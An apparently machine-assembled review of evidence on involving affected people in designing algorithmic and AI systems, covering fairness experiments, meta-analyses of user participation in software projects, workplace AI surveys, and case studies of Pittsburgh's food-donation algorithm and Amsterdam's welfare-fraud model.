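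The finding about factors seems to conflict with what happened in Allegheny County, where adding a factor that screeners had requested raised their confidence in the score. But the screeners had a reason for wanting that factor, whereas people recruited online for a short task may not care much which variables a model uses.

### Hearing how an algorithm was developed

Most people affected by an AI system will never help design it, but they might still consider it fairer if they knew who did. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) tested a version of this idea with 579 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

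Each worker read about an algorithm that supposedly decided who would get a "Masters" qualification, which gives access to better-paid work. The researchers randomly varied the description, including who had built the algorithm and whether its error rates differed by gender, age and race. They then told each worker that they had passed or failed. This result was also random, which the workers learned at the end. The workers rated the process on six questions, mostly about fairness, and the researchers averaged their answers into a score from 1 to 7.

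| What the worker learned | Change in fairness rating |
|---|---|
| They failed, rather than passed | −1.04 |
| Error rates differed between groups, rather than being similar | −0.40 |
| In-house computer scientists built it, rather than an outside company | +0.13 (not significant) |
| In-house computer scientists and other staff built it, rather than an outside company | +0.20 (not significant) |
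| Staff review each decision, rather than leaving it to the algorithm | +0.09 (not significant) |
| The organisation publishes details of the algorithm, rather than nothing | −0.15 (not significant) |

Facts about how the organisation developed and used the algorithm explained less than 1 percent of the variation in ratings, but they did matter in combination with bias. Unequal error rates lowered the rating by about a point more when an outside company had built the algorithm than when an in-house team had. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers may have assumed an in-house team had good reasons for the unequal errors, and trusted an outside company less to look after their interests.

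The experiment provides limited evidence about participation, partly because no description said that Mechanical Turk workers had helped design the algorithm. The "other staff" were company employees. Some workers may not have believed what they read or known what difference it would make. The estimate for the broader team is also imprecise and is compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of almost half a point.

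The effect of passing or failing is much clearer, and it matters for anyone who tests a participatory design by asking people whether it is fair. Suppose one algorithm passes 80 percent of applicants and another passes 50 percent. By the estimate above, the first would score about 0.3 points higher for fairness just because more of the people rating it had passed. That difference is larger than any of the development effects in the table.

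### Design teams with and without users

To find out whether participation changes a design, researchers have to compare designs. *The Value of Codesign* (Trischler, Pervan and colleagues, 2018) compared designs for library services, not AI, at three Australian university libraries. Some teams consisted only of library professionals, one only of library users, and others of both. The researchers drew team members at random from a pool of professionals and a pool of users who had volunteered.

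In two of the four contests, teams spent several hours developing new ways to use library resources. In the other two, they designed the entrance, layout and interior of a new learning space. Five to eight experienced library staff rated the ideas from 1 to 10 for user benefit, feasibility and novelty, without knowing which team had produced them. The table shows the number of comparisons in which mixed teams scored higher or lower by a statistically significant margin.

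| Mixed teams compared with | Comparisons | User benefit | Feasibility | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals only, library resources | 5 | 3 higher | 1 lower | 1 higher, 1 lower |
| Professionals only, learning space | 9 | 5 higher | 7 lower | 5 higher |
| Users only, learning space | 9 | 4 higher, 2 lower | 8 lower | 9 higher |

Judges tended to rate mixed teams' ideas as more useful and more original, but harder to carry out. In the first two contests, the significant gains in user benefit were between 1.1 and 1.7 points. Teams made up only of professionals had tried to compensate for the absence of users, and one acted out a student's first visit to the library. The mixed teams' advantage suggests that these efforts did not fully replace working with students.

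Professionals in the mixed teams treated the session as a chance to learn what students wanted, and may have assumed that somebody would deal with practical problems later. This could help explain those teams' low feasibility scores. The team of users disagreed early on and decided to aim for a floor plan that the library might build. Its ideas were more feasible but less original.

How well a team worked together seems to have affected its results. Two mixed teams scored significantly lower than the users-only team for user benefit on the entrance, by 1.0 and 1.9 points. After settling their disagreements, they scored higher on the interior, by 1.4 and 2.3 points. Conflict appeared only in the learning-space contests, where each team had to agree on a single floor plan. Teams working on library resources could avoid arguments by submitting several ideas.

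A companion study, *Team diversity and its management in a co-design team*, adds that when users have different objectives, the design can become too specific for a wider market. But the researchers observed teamwork rather than assigning it at random, so a team that was struggling with the task for some other reason might also have argued more.

The bigger weakness is the small number of teams. There were 11 mixed teams, but only three teams of professionals and one of users, and each contest had a single comparison team. If that team happened to include four unusually cautious professionals, its ideas would score low for novelty in every comparison. Having eight judges makes it clearer that one team's idea was better than another's, but not that including users was the reason. The nine comparisons in the second row all compare one of just three mixed teams with the same team of professionals.

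The judges were also library staff, so "user benefit" means what staff thought would benefit users. The users were volunteers with strong views about what the library needed. Trischler and colleagues wanted such people, but the volunteers' ideas may not suit students who rarely visit. No indirect stakeholders took part. The libraries kept the final decision about what to build, so the experiment is evidence about collaboration between staff and users, not about giving users power.

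### A missing experiment

The most relevant experiment would randomly assign AI projects either to consult affected people or to design the system with them. Judges would then compare the systems without knowing which method produced each one. A brief search of arXiv papers posted since January 2025 found no such trial, though a longer search of other databases might find one.

Cost is one likely reason that such trials are rare. The unit to compare is a whole project or design team, not a person. A standard rule of thumb for the number of teams per condition is

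n ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of scores among teams working in the same way, and δ is the difference that researchers want to detect. This sample size gives them about an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference of that size. If σ is 1.5 points on a ten-point scale and δ is 1 point, they need 36 teams in each condition. With four people per team, two conditions require 288 people.

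*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026) had no comparison group, but it shows what researchers should measure in a trial that varies how much say people have. Fell helped 12 people in the United Kingdom design AI agents to represent their views on home energy. A language model wrote a description of each person from their survey answers. The person then corrected it in an interview, compared the agent's answers with their own in three scenarios, and refined the description if the answers differed too much.

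Fell then surveyed the participants about new scenarios and put the same scenarios to their agents. Later in the survey, without having seen the agents' new answers, 10 of the 12 people strongly agreed that their agent represented them well. But the agents' answers matched the people's only some of the time. The agents never chose the neutral option, though people sometimes did, and the agents' answers were more alike than the people's. One scenario proposed slowing electric car charging when little renewable power was available. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides on it, the agent was in favour and the person against.

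One participant opposed a special energy tariff for poorer households, so the description now included this view. The agent then opposed a similar proposal in the later survey, but the participant was neutral about it. The participant's input had changed the design, but the agent still did not represent them on that proposal.

Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". People mostly saw their agents succeed because the interview let them fix failures. They may also have felt proud of something they had helped to make, and they couldn't see that everyone else's agent was giving much the same answers. But the study had no group that received ready-made agents, so it can't show that co-design caused the trust. People's views on unfamiliar topics also shift, so some of the mismatches may reflect a change of mind.

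Even a large randomised trial would leave some questions open. An experiment can last a few hours, while an AI system may run for years and its owner may change it many times. A forecaster who loses a 50-cent bonus has much less at stake than a parent who faces an investigation. Experimenters guarantee the control they promise, but a manager can take it back. Random assignment can't easily reproduce how people gain power for themselves, as the parents and teachers in St. Paul did when they organised to block an algorithm.

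The forecasting experiments also leave out conflicts of values. Every participant wanted an accurate forecast, and the forecasts could be checked against a correct answer. Families and caseworkers may disagree about how many wrongful investigations are worth risking to avoid one missed case, and a test score can't resolve that disagreement.

### Small and illusory control

A company could use these results cynically, giving people a trivial amount of control so that they accept a system it has no intention of improving. This might take very little control. Permission to adjust forecasts by 2 percentiles raised the share of people choosing the model from 47 to 68 percent, yet a 2-percentile change in the right direction only reduces an error of 17.5 percentiles to 15.5.

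That control was small but not illusory, because participants knew the limit and had to type it out before they began. Control is illusory when people believe they can change more than they can, and some projects described as co-design may create that impression. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) reports criticism of AI projects that hold a single workshop or focus group to get feedback on something designers have already made.

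Even real but minor control can make later changes less likely. Dietvorst and colleagues warn managers that employees who have to use an algorithm's forecasts unchanged may become dissatisfied or "push for a change". But pushing for a change is one way that passive stakeholders become active, and being allowed to adjust the output slightly might satisfy people who would otherwise have demanded a better model.

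The main reply is that acceptance can have real benefits, since a good tool that nobody uses helps nobody. In the forecasting studies, people who rejected the model usually did worse. Whether an adjustable tool improves decisions depends on how many more people use it and how much their adjustments harm it. Let a be the share who use the model when they can't adjust it, and b the share when they can. Let G be how much larger people's errors are without the model, and h how much error their adjustments add. Adjustment then lowers the average error if

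(b − a) × G > b × h

In the first forecasting study, a was 0.32 and b was 0.76 with a 10-percentile limit on adjustments. In the second round of the third study, the average error was 24.5 percentiles for people who relied on their own forecasts and 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged, so G was about 6.3. Combining these figures suggests that adjustments could add up to about 3.6 percentiles of error before they cancelled out the benefit of wider use. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different samples and people chose their own methods. In the same round of the third study, error was about 2 percentiles higher with free adjustment than with the unchanged model, and no higher with the 10-percentile limit.

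By the same formula, the reply fails when G is zero and people's adjustments reduce accuracy. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) had 292 people choose between recommendations from an algorithm and from an equally accurate person. Letting people monitor and adjust the recommendations raised their preference for the algorithm by 7 percentage points but made the resulting decisions less accurate. Because the two sources were equally accurate, G was zero, so wider use of the algorithm could not offset the harm from the adjustments. Participants were also less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

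Allegheny's call workers did better when a glitch produced wrong scores, perhaps because they had learned things from the call that weren't in the model's data. Control over output is probably most valuable to people who have information the system lacks.

Acceptance also matters when a decision has no correct answer. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 181 people that tested a display combining predicted support for a policy with personal experiences collected by an AI interviewer. The display increased participants' trust, understanding of others and sense that the process was legitimate, even though every participant encountered decisions they disagreed with. A community benefits if people who are disappointed by a decision can still regard it as fair. But the experiment measured attitudes, and a similar display might also make people more willing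 to accept a decision they ought to challenge.

Acceptance can also conflict with quality. *Participatory design of teacher dashboards* (Van Leeuwen, Strauß and Rummel, 2023) describes a possible tension between involving teachers, which encourages them to use a system, and basing its design on educational theory. A team might have to choose between a display that teachers ask for and one that research suggests would serve them better.

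Who benefits also matters. In the forecasting experiments, the person who gained control also earned or lost the bonus. With a screening tool, the screener might get control and satisfaction, while a family suffers the consequences of a mistake. Even if adjusting scores makes screeners trust the tool more, families benefit only if the screeners then make better decisions about them.

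## Statistical studies of software projects and workplaces

For decades, businesses have involved staff in designing accounting, ordering and planning software, and researchers have surveyed thousands of the people who took part. They usually ask how much users participated and how well the system turned out, then check whether the two are correlated. Most of the statistics on involvement come from these studies, though almost none of them concern AI.

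### Taking part and caring about the result

Researchers long used "user involvement" to mean two different things. *Rethinking the Concept of User Involvement* (Barki and Hartwick, 1989) proposed separate terms for them. "User participation" is what users or their representatives do during development. "User involvement", which could more clearly be called psychological involvement, is how important and personally relevant a user considers the system. An employee might attend every design meeting because her manager sent her, without caring how the software turns out, while a colleague who will use it all day might care a great deal but never be invited.

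Mixing the two meanings can make participation look more effective than it is, because people who care about a system may like it whether or not they helped design it. For instance, a survey of 505 managers measured involvement by how important and risky they found their computing work and how much status they thought it gave them. Managers could score high on that measure without having taken part in design. Yet Harris and Weistroffer (2009), in *A New Look at the Relationship between User Involvement in Systems Development*, count the survey as evidence that involvement works, because they deliberately treat both meanings as one.

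Barki and Hartwick (1994), in *Measuring User Participation, User Involvement, and User Attitude*, developed separate questionnaires for the three concepts so that later researchers could distinguish them. Hartwick and Barki (1994), in *Explaining the Role of User Participation in Information System Use*, proposed that participation increases use through psychological involvement: people who take part come to feel that the system matters to them, so they use it more. If that is right, participation can increase use of a system without changing its features.

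The kind of participation also seems to matter. McLeod, MacDonell and Doolin (2007) report in *User Participation in Contemporary IS Development* that Hartwick and Barki found that having overall responsibility for a project affected users' attitudes more than doing hands-on work or evaluating the developers' work did.

### From a third of studies to nearly all of them

The early results were discouraging. Harris and Weistroffer report that in a review of studies from 1959 to 1981, only about a third showed a positive correlation between participation and success. In a second review, of 19 studies from 1982 to 1992, slightly more than a third did.

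Counting successes like this can miss a small effect if most of the studies are too small to detect it. A meta-analysis avoids this problem by pooling the studies' numbers. In *The effect of user engagement on system success*, Hwang and Thorn (1999) pooled 25 studies and examined six measures of success. Participation had a moderate positive correlation with system quality, use, user satisfaction and impact on the organisation, but a minimal correlation with impact on individuals. Psychological involvement generally correlated more strongly with success than participation did.

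Jun He and William King (2008), in *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development*, synthesised 82 studies and concluded that participation was minimally to moderately beneficial, with stronger effects on attitudes and behaviour than on productivity. They compared their results with a meta-analysis of employee participation in management generally, and found similar effects on attitudes but smaller ones on productivity.

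He and King conclude from this difference that a team that mainly wants people to accept a system should arrange participation so that users come to care about it, while a team that wants productivity gains should use participation to teach developers what they need to know about the work. A project could easily do one and neglect the other.

Harris and Weistroffer then reviewed 28 studies published between 1996 and 2009, describing each one instead of pooling the numbers. They report that 27 found more success with more involvement. That count is generous because it includes a laboratory experiment with 60 students in which the overall effect of participation on satisfaction was not statistically significant (p = 0.20), and the effects on use and resistance were even weaker. Harris and Weistroffer list the hypothesis as supported, but the effect the experiment did find depended on users'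 expertise.

*Does Involving Users in Software Development Really Influence System Success?* (Abelein, Sharp and Paech, 2013) reports the most favourable figure. Of its 133 correlations, drawn from 86 studies, 92 percent were positive. But the paper included only statistically significant correlations, which excluded any study that found no clear link.

Suppose, for illustration, that the true correlation is only 0.1 and many researchers each survey 100 people. About 17 percent of them would find a significant positive correlation, and almost none would find a significant negative one. A review of only the significant results would find nearly all of them positive, even though about five in six studies found no significant correlation. The 92 percent is therefore good evidence about the direction of the link but poor evidence about its size. It is also compatible with the early reviews, in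 which most studies failed to find an effect.

The results were less consistent for keeping projects on time and within budget. Those 12 correlations ranged from −0.47 to 0.51, and three were negative. Participation may help a team avoid expensive mistakes, but meetings also take time.

### What a moderate correlation means

A correlation runs from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other. The table gives some of the correlations with participation that Harris and Weistroffer report.

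| Who or what the researchers surveyed | Outcome | Correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 151 development projects | User satisfaction | 0.42 | 17% |
| 172 information systems managers | User satisfaction | 0.57 | 33% |
| Managers and users at 78 companies | System use | 0.37 | 14% |
| 72 project managers | Project completion | 0.36 | 13% |
| 17 project managers and 147 users | User satisfaction | 0.32 | 10% |
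| The same 17 managers and 147 users | Effect on users' jobs | 0.61 | 37% |

In the first row, participation accounts for about 17 percent of the variation in satisfaction. Everything else, including the developers' skill and the users' training, accounts for the rest. If both measures follow a bell curve, the project with more participation in a randomly chosen pair would also have the more satisfied users about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. This improvement is worthwhile if participation causes it.

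Satisfaction is also by far the most common measure of success, accounting for 65 of the 133 correlations that Abelein and colleagues collected. Only 5 of the 28 studies in Harris and Weistroffer's review clearly measured something other than what people thought or reported, and 3 of those are hard to trust.

The three studies are by James Hunton, an accounting professor, and would be the best evidence in the review if they could be trusted. One randomly assigned 516 accountants to three groups: people whose opinions could influence a new system, people who gave opinions only after the decisions, and people who gave none. It measured the percentage of late payments to suppliers, and only the first group did clearly better than the others. However, Retraction Watch's *Accounting professor notches 30 (!) retractions after misconduct finding* (2015) reports that a university investigation concluded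 in 2014 that Hunton had fabricated data in two papers and may have destroyed evidence. Retraction Watch later counted 37 retractions. This doesn't prove that the three studies are unsound, but no conclusion should rest on them. Harris and Weistroffer's advice to let users both voice opinions and choose between options seems to be based largely on two of them.

The results of the remaining two studies differ. In the first, 180 students worked with forecasting software. When they could customize the software, they overrode 16 percent of its forecasts, compared with 37 percent when they could not. They had more confidence in the customized software, but it was often worse, since in about half of cases they had picked forecasting models that were far from the most accurate.

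The second study compared 38 decision-support systems for farming by units sold and market share. Users had influenced the design of all but one of the successful systems, and had little or no part in any of the unsuccessful ones. More than half of the unsuccessful systems worked reasonably well technically, so users may have helped more with fitting products to farmers' needs than with making them work. However, the researchers mostly interviewed managers and developers, who already knew which products had sold when they described how much influence users had.

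### When participation helps more

Averages conceal a good deal of variation between projects. McKeen, Guimaraes and Wetherbe (1994), in *The Relationship Between User Participation and User Satisfaction*, studied 151 projects in eight organisations and tested four conditions that might explain it. Their results fall into two patterns, which a simple equation can distinguish:

satisfaction = a + b × participation + c × condition + d × participation × condition

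If d is positive, participation helps more when the condition is stronger. McKeen and colleagues found this for the complexity of the users' task and of the system. If c is positive and d is zero, a stronger condition goes with higher satisfaction, however much people participate. They found this for users' influence and for communication between users and developers.

The result for complexity makes sense if participation helps by giving developers information. They can probably guess what a simple payroll form needs, but not how an experienced planner handles late deliveries. In a survey of 78 Korean firms, participation likewise made little difference when the work was easy and the information required was simple.

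The result for influence is more relevant to active and passive stakeholders. It suggests that a user who attends two meetings and gets her way may be happier than one who attends twenty and does not. Interviews from eight other projects fit this. Users who shared substantial work with developers tended to get successful systems, while those who had a token role or trusted the developers' judgement did not become much more satisfied. But a later survey of 228 project managers and users found no significant effect of influence on satisfaction after accounting for participation and other factors.

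Users' expertise also changes the effect of participation. In *An Empirical Test of the Contingency Approach to User Participation*, Saleem (1996) ran an experiment with 60 students and surveyed 64 organisations. People who considered themselves experts in the work were unlikely to accept a system unless they had substantially influenced its design, while other users were likely to accept it either way.

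Saleem suggests choosing experts for design teams, which is reasonable if the aim is acceptance. But if non-experts accept a system regardless of how much influence they had on it, their acceptance is weak evidence that it serves them well. A team that involves only the people likely to object could gain the whole workforce's acceptance and still overlook what most workers need.

Participation can also help at some stages and not others. McKeen and Guimaraes (1997), in *Successful Strategies for User Participation in Systems Development*, examined 31 activities and linked 15 of them to higher satisfaction. Harris and Weistroffer report that participation was most consistently useful in judging feasibility, identifying information needs, designing forms, screens and reports, and installing the system. For complex systems, it also helped in defining the project, testing the software and approving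 schedules. McKeen and Guimaraes found no sign that participation did harm, even where it was relatively unnecessary, although some writers have warned that ignoring users' suggestions may be worse than never asking for them.

### Workers consulted about AI

Statistical research on AI at work is much newer. *Social dialogue and collective bargaining in the age of artificial intelligence* (Cazes, 2023) reports on a survey of 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in manufacturing and finance in seven countries, conducted by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Where companies consulted workers or their representatives about new technology, respondents were 9 percentage points more likely to say that AI had improved health and safety.

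Cazes attributes these answers to workers, but according to a note below the results, employers answered the questions about both consultation and AI's effects. If the note is right, the 9-point gap shows that managers who said they consulted people were more likely to say their AI was working well. Cazes acknowledges that the survey cannot establish cause and effect, and that being consulted might make people feel better about AI "even if little has changed". The OECD planned to repeat its surveys in 2026.

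Cazes also analysed a 2019 survey of 45,420 workplaces in 33 European countries. The survey covered technologies such as robots that work alongside people, wearable devices, and systems that monitor staff or set the pace of their work. Some of these may not involve AI. Workplaces with such technology were less likely to expose workers to heavy loads. This difference was 3 percentage points larger where there was a works council, a body that employees elect to represent them, and 4 points larger where there was an elected health and safety representative or committee. These differences are small, and representation might not have caused them. In one result, for software that monitors performance, representation was instead linked to more repetitive arm movements. Cazes suggests that workers might sometimes organise because conditions are bad.

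Better lifting arrangements would at least change the workplace and not just how people feel. One possible explanation, from research Cazes cites, is that workplaces with representatives tend to have more varied jobs. These are harder to monitor, which may steer employers towards AI that improves working conditions. Representation may also affect whether firms adopt a technology at all. One German study found less automation in firms with works councils, except where many employees did physically demanding work. In those firms, works councils seemed to encourage automation. A Europe-wide study, however, found more robots where workers had representation.

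Milanez (2023), in *The Impact of AI on the Workplace*, drew on nearly 100 OECD case studies and found that works councils in Austria and Germany were able to influence the design of AI systems. Directly involving workers also reduced their anxiety about losing their jobs and made them more willing to engage with the technology. The firms had agreed to take part, so they may have been unusually proud of how they had introduced AI.

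The most detailed recent figures come from Germany, where Krzywdzinski and Wotschack surveyed managers at 385 companies in 2024 and 440 in 2025 and interviewed works council members at more than half of them (*The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, 2026). They found that some companies regularly gave their works councils a substantive part in introducing technology. At companies that did not, conflicts typically arose over how long AI trials should last, whether to bring in outside experts, and how to handle data and performance monitoring.

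heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation*, a news report on the survey, states that management actively involved the works council from the outset in about 53 percent of cases, and that employees in these companies reported stressful increases in workload less often. The survey did not interview ordinary employees, however, so this presumably reflects what managers or council members said about them. Every company surveyed had a works council, which means the results can compare close cooperation with poor cooperation but can't show what happens without a council.

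Managers and works council members also saw the same technology differently. About 76 percent of managers thought AI raised productivity, compared with 62 percent of council members. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack add that even where the averages were similar, the manager and the council member at the same company often disagreed. If researchers surveyed only one of them, their conclusion about the company could therefore depend on which one they chose.

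Only 4 companies reported a specific agreement on AI with their works council in 2024, and 31 did in 2025. These are still a small minority. But an agreement is better evidence of power than a favourable opinion, because it can bind management. Neither this count nor *Mehr Arbeit, weniger Jobs?* (2026), an analysis of another German survey of works councils, shows whether such agreements changed any AI system. In the second survey, many council members reported that AI had reduced workloads, and jobs had increased slightly after two years, but again there were no companies without councils for comparison.

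Researchers are starting to use better comparisons. ZEW's *Technologisation*, a summary of a German study of robots, describes following similar workers in similar plants, some with works councils and some without. Matching removes differences recorded in the data, such as plant size and wage level, but not unrecorded ones, such as managers' competence. Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker voice and AI adoption* describes a project that would measure a design outcome directly by combining company records with new employer surveys to examine whether worker representation affects which kinds of AI a firm adopts and how it uses them.

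### How much of the correlation could be an illusion

When one person rates both participation and success, the two answers can be linked even if the facts are not. A satisfied user may remember having had more say than she did, and a cheerful person may give high marks to everything. Suppose general attitude accounts for a share m₁ of the variation in people's ratings of participation and m₂ of the variation in their ratings of satisfaction. If nothing else connects the two, their correlation will be

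r = √(m₁ × m₂)

When both shares are 0.4, the correlation is 0.4, about what researchers found in the 151 projects. Attitude probably explains less of people's answers than that, but even shares of 0.2 would produce a correlation of 0.2.

In one study in Harris and Weistroffer's review, researchers asked 150 users and systems analysts about users' participation. The users rated their own participation more highly than the analysts did. Users who thought they had participated more were also more likely to accept the system, but the analysts' ratings had no correlation with users' acceptance. Analysts may not notice everything users contribute, so their ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, but the study shows that the result can depend on who is answering. Similarly, the information systems managers whom McLeod and colleagues surveyed in New Zealand considered participation beneficial,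 but many were probably judging an approach they had chosen themselves.

Good management could also produce a correlation by encouraging participation and improving systems in other ways. Suppose the quality of management has a correlation of 0.5 with participation and 0.6 with satisfaction. That alone would create a correlation between participation and satisfaction of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. If researchers observe 0.42, the correlation that remains after accounting for management is

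(0.42 − 0.30) / √((1 − 0.5²) × (1 − 0.6²)) ≈ 0.17

Participation would then account for about 3 percent of the remaining variation in satisfaction instead of 17 percent of the total. The figures for management are invented, but the concern is realistic because management support had a correlation of 0.27 with satisfaction in the survey of 17 project managers and 147 users, nearly as high as the 0.32 for participation.

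Other biases could instead make participation look less useful than it is. A survey of 32 American companies found more participation in more complex projects, which are presumably also more likely to go wrong. Managers may also bring users in because a project is already in trouble. Either bias might explain some of the negative correlations with time and budget.

The timing of a survey can also affect its results. One researcher interviewed 18 people at five points while a company introduced new business software. Users accepted the system at first, then doubted it, resisted it and rejected it outright, but accepted it again by the end, so a single survey could have recorded success or failure depending on the month.

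### What carries over to AI

The findings about complexity probably apply to AI, at least for staff who use it in complicated work that developers don't know well. Saleem's result on expertise also fits Allegheny County's call-screening staff, who often overrode a tool they had little power to change. The forecasting study is a warning for AI in particular, because users can easily become attached to a model without being able to tell how accurate it is.

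The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over to AI. The 1990s list of useful activities includes designing screens and reports, but not choosing training data, deciding what a model should predict or setting a threshold. Many firms also buy their AI from other companies. In the German survey, 61 percent of companies worked closely with specialised software firms to introduce or use AI. A works council can negotiate with the employer over how to use such a system, but Cazes notes that the employer may be unable to explain the system's decisions because the developer has not disclosed enough about it.

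Nearly all the people in these studies were also direct stakeholders, and they were often only a selection of that group. McLeod and colleagues describe organisations that use the same few representatives for one project after another, even when these people do different jobs from the staff they represent. People who never use a system hardly appear in the studies, so these correlations can't be used to predict what involving them would change.

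## Case studies: systems designed with and without the people affected

A case study follows one system closely enough to show who asked for what and whether the designers agreed. It can also include people who never use the system, whom the workplace surveys mostly missed. One of the most detailed cases concerns surplus food in Pittsburgh.

### Stakeholders' models vote on food donations

412 Food Rescue is a non-profit that collects food shops and caterers would otherwise throw away. When a donor calls, a dispatcher chooses a recipient organisation, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives the food there. Dispatchers sometimes handled more than 100 donations a day and often chose the most convenient recipient. As a result, 20 percent of recipient organisations received 70 percent of donations.

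The organisation wanted an algorithm to help dispatchers, which meant deciding how to balance distance against need. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so always choosing the nearest recipient would save volunteers time but send less food to poor neighbourhoods. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues let stakeholders set this balance. They worked for a year with 3 staff members, 8 recipient organisations, 6 donors and 6 volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one).

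Each participant built a model of their own views. They first answered 40 to 50 questions, each about which of two imaginary recipients should get a donation. The recipients differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and the time since their last donation, which the researchers had selected from earlier interviews with stakeholders. Software then learned to score any possible recipient:

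score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a fact about the recipient, and each w is a weight that the software estimated from the participant's answers.

Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Fifteen people made both a written rule and a learned model, saw how well each predicted their answers to 50 new questions, and chose one. Ten chose the learned model. Among the 14 people with complete results, the learned models matched 83 percent of answers on average and the written rules 78 percent. One man preferred his rule, even though it matched 76 percent of his answers and the learned model matched 90 percent, because he trusted principles more than his reactions to single cases. A staff member found that her written rule favoured poor areas but her answers favoured short trips. How researchers ask people what they want can therefore affect the design.

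For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. The dispatcher sees the 12 highest-ranked recipients and makes the final choice. Participants also said how much each group's vote should count. They could have taken more power from the staff, but on average they gave the staff 46 percent of the vote, mainly because the staff knew the whole operation. They gave recipient organisations 24 percent, volunteers 19 percent and donors 11 percent. Since there were only three staff members, each had about 15 percent of the vote, compared with about 3 percent for each recipient organisation or volunteer and 2 percent for each donor.

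Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had allocated over five months in 2018.

| | Dispatchers' decisions | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of donations per recipient organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to any one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Gini index of inequality (0 is equal shares, 100 is one organisation getting everything) | 68 | 42 |
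| Median poverty rate where recipients' clients live | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread donations more evenly than dispatchers had, sent more of them to poor areas and shortened the typical trip. The greater evenness probably owed little to participants' views. Dispatchers had tended to pick organisations they remembered using recently, and choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, even lower than the algorithm's. Random choice did not favour poor areas, so the shift towards them is better evidence of the participants' influence.

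A designer working alone could also have told an algorithm to favour poor areas. The researchers could have rerun the test with only the staff's models to find out what the other stakeholders added, but the published comparisons are only with dispatchers and random choice. The staff's models might well have produced different results, because the staff cared far more about travel time and the date of the last donation than about anything else, while the other groups weighted most factors about equally. The test also excluded recipients that were closed or didn't take the type of food on offer, but apparently included those that would have turned a donation down.

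Participants also learned about each other's priorities. One staff member had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but learned from their models that many did not. One volunteer trusted the organisation less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

The people who eat the food took no part, although they may have had the most at stake. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients usually don't know how food reaches a pantry, and that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them. Staff at recipient organisations spoke for them. All but one of the participants were White.

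Dispatchers now use a simpler tool that grew out of the research partnership. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution* describes software that removes recipients that are closed or can't take the food, then ranks the rest, favoring those that are nearby or haven't received food for a while. A dispatch coordinator at 412 Food Rescue says the tool helps staff reach newer and underserved recipients, but the article gives no figures and does not mention individual models or votes.

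Distance and time since the last donation are the two factors the staff's models had emphasised. The tool does not use data on food insecurity because, according to the company, that data has geographical gaps. The omission did not reflect anyone's preferences, but the result is still closer to the staff's priorities than to those of the other groups. Donors, recipients and volunteers were active stakeholders in the research algorithm because their votes determined its rankings, but this did not give them control over the product that followed.

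### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

The participants in Pittsburgh all wanted to get food to people who needed it. Welfare recipients in Amsterdam had less reason to support Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications the city should investigate for errors or fraud. Investigators can request bank records and make unannounced home visits. More than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing, according to a city adviser's figures in *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), an investigation by journalists from three organisations.

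The city began designing the model in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more real errors. Officials had good reason to be careful, because the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and falsely accused nearly 35,000 parents. The scandal brought down the government in 2021.

In autumn 2021, the city consulted the Participation Council on its plan. The council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, could advise but not decide. In March 2022, after two more meetings, it advised the city to stop. The council considered the use of year of birth as a risk factor discriminatory and objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control. It also argued that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

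The city acted on part of this advice by reducing the number of variables and removing age and others that might discriminate, but it continued with the project. This is unusually good evidence that passive stakeholders changed a design. The council objected to a specific variable, the developers removed it, and both the journalists and Openresearch.amsterdam, which published an account of the consultation, credit the council. But the developers were already looking for sources of bias and might have removed age without being asked.

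The pilot's manager thought the council would never have approved, because there was "too much emotion" in the group. But the council's distrust seems common among people in its position. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI for welfare decisions and did not change their basic rejection of it.

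The model used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and learned from 3,400 past investigations. Nationality was not among the 15, but the model still treated people of different nationalities differently. The results in the table are for the model's first version and are from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which explains the journalists' analysis.

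| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but harder on Dutch applicants by the last, since a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose to equalise the second measure, which spreads the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups. That is a reasonable choice, but when real problems are more common in one group's applications than in another's, closing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on others.

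The Participation Council has no part in this choice in either the city's account or the journalists'. It had stopped engaging with the project about six months after the first presentation. Leaving made its opposition clear, but it also meant that nobody spoke for benefit recipients when the developers made later decisions about fairness. Any group that objects to a whole system but can't block it faces this dilemma.

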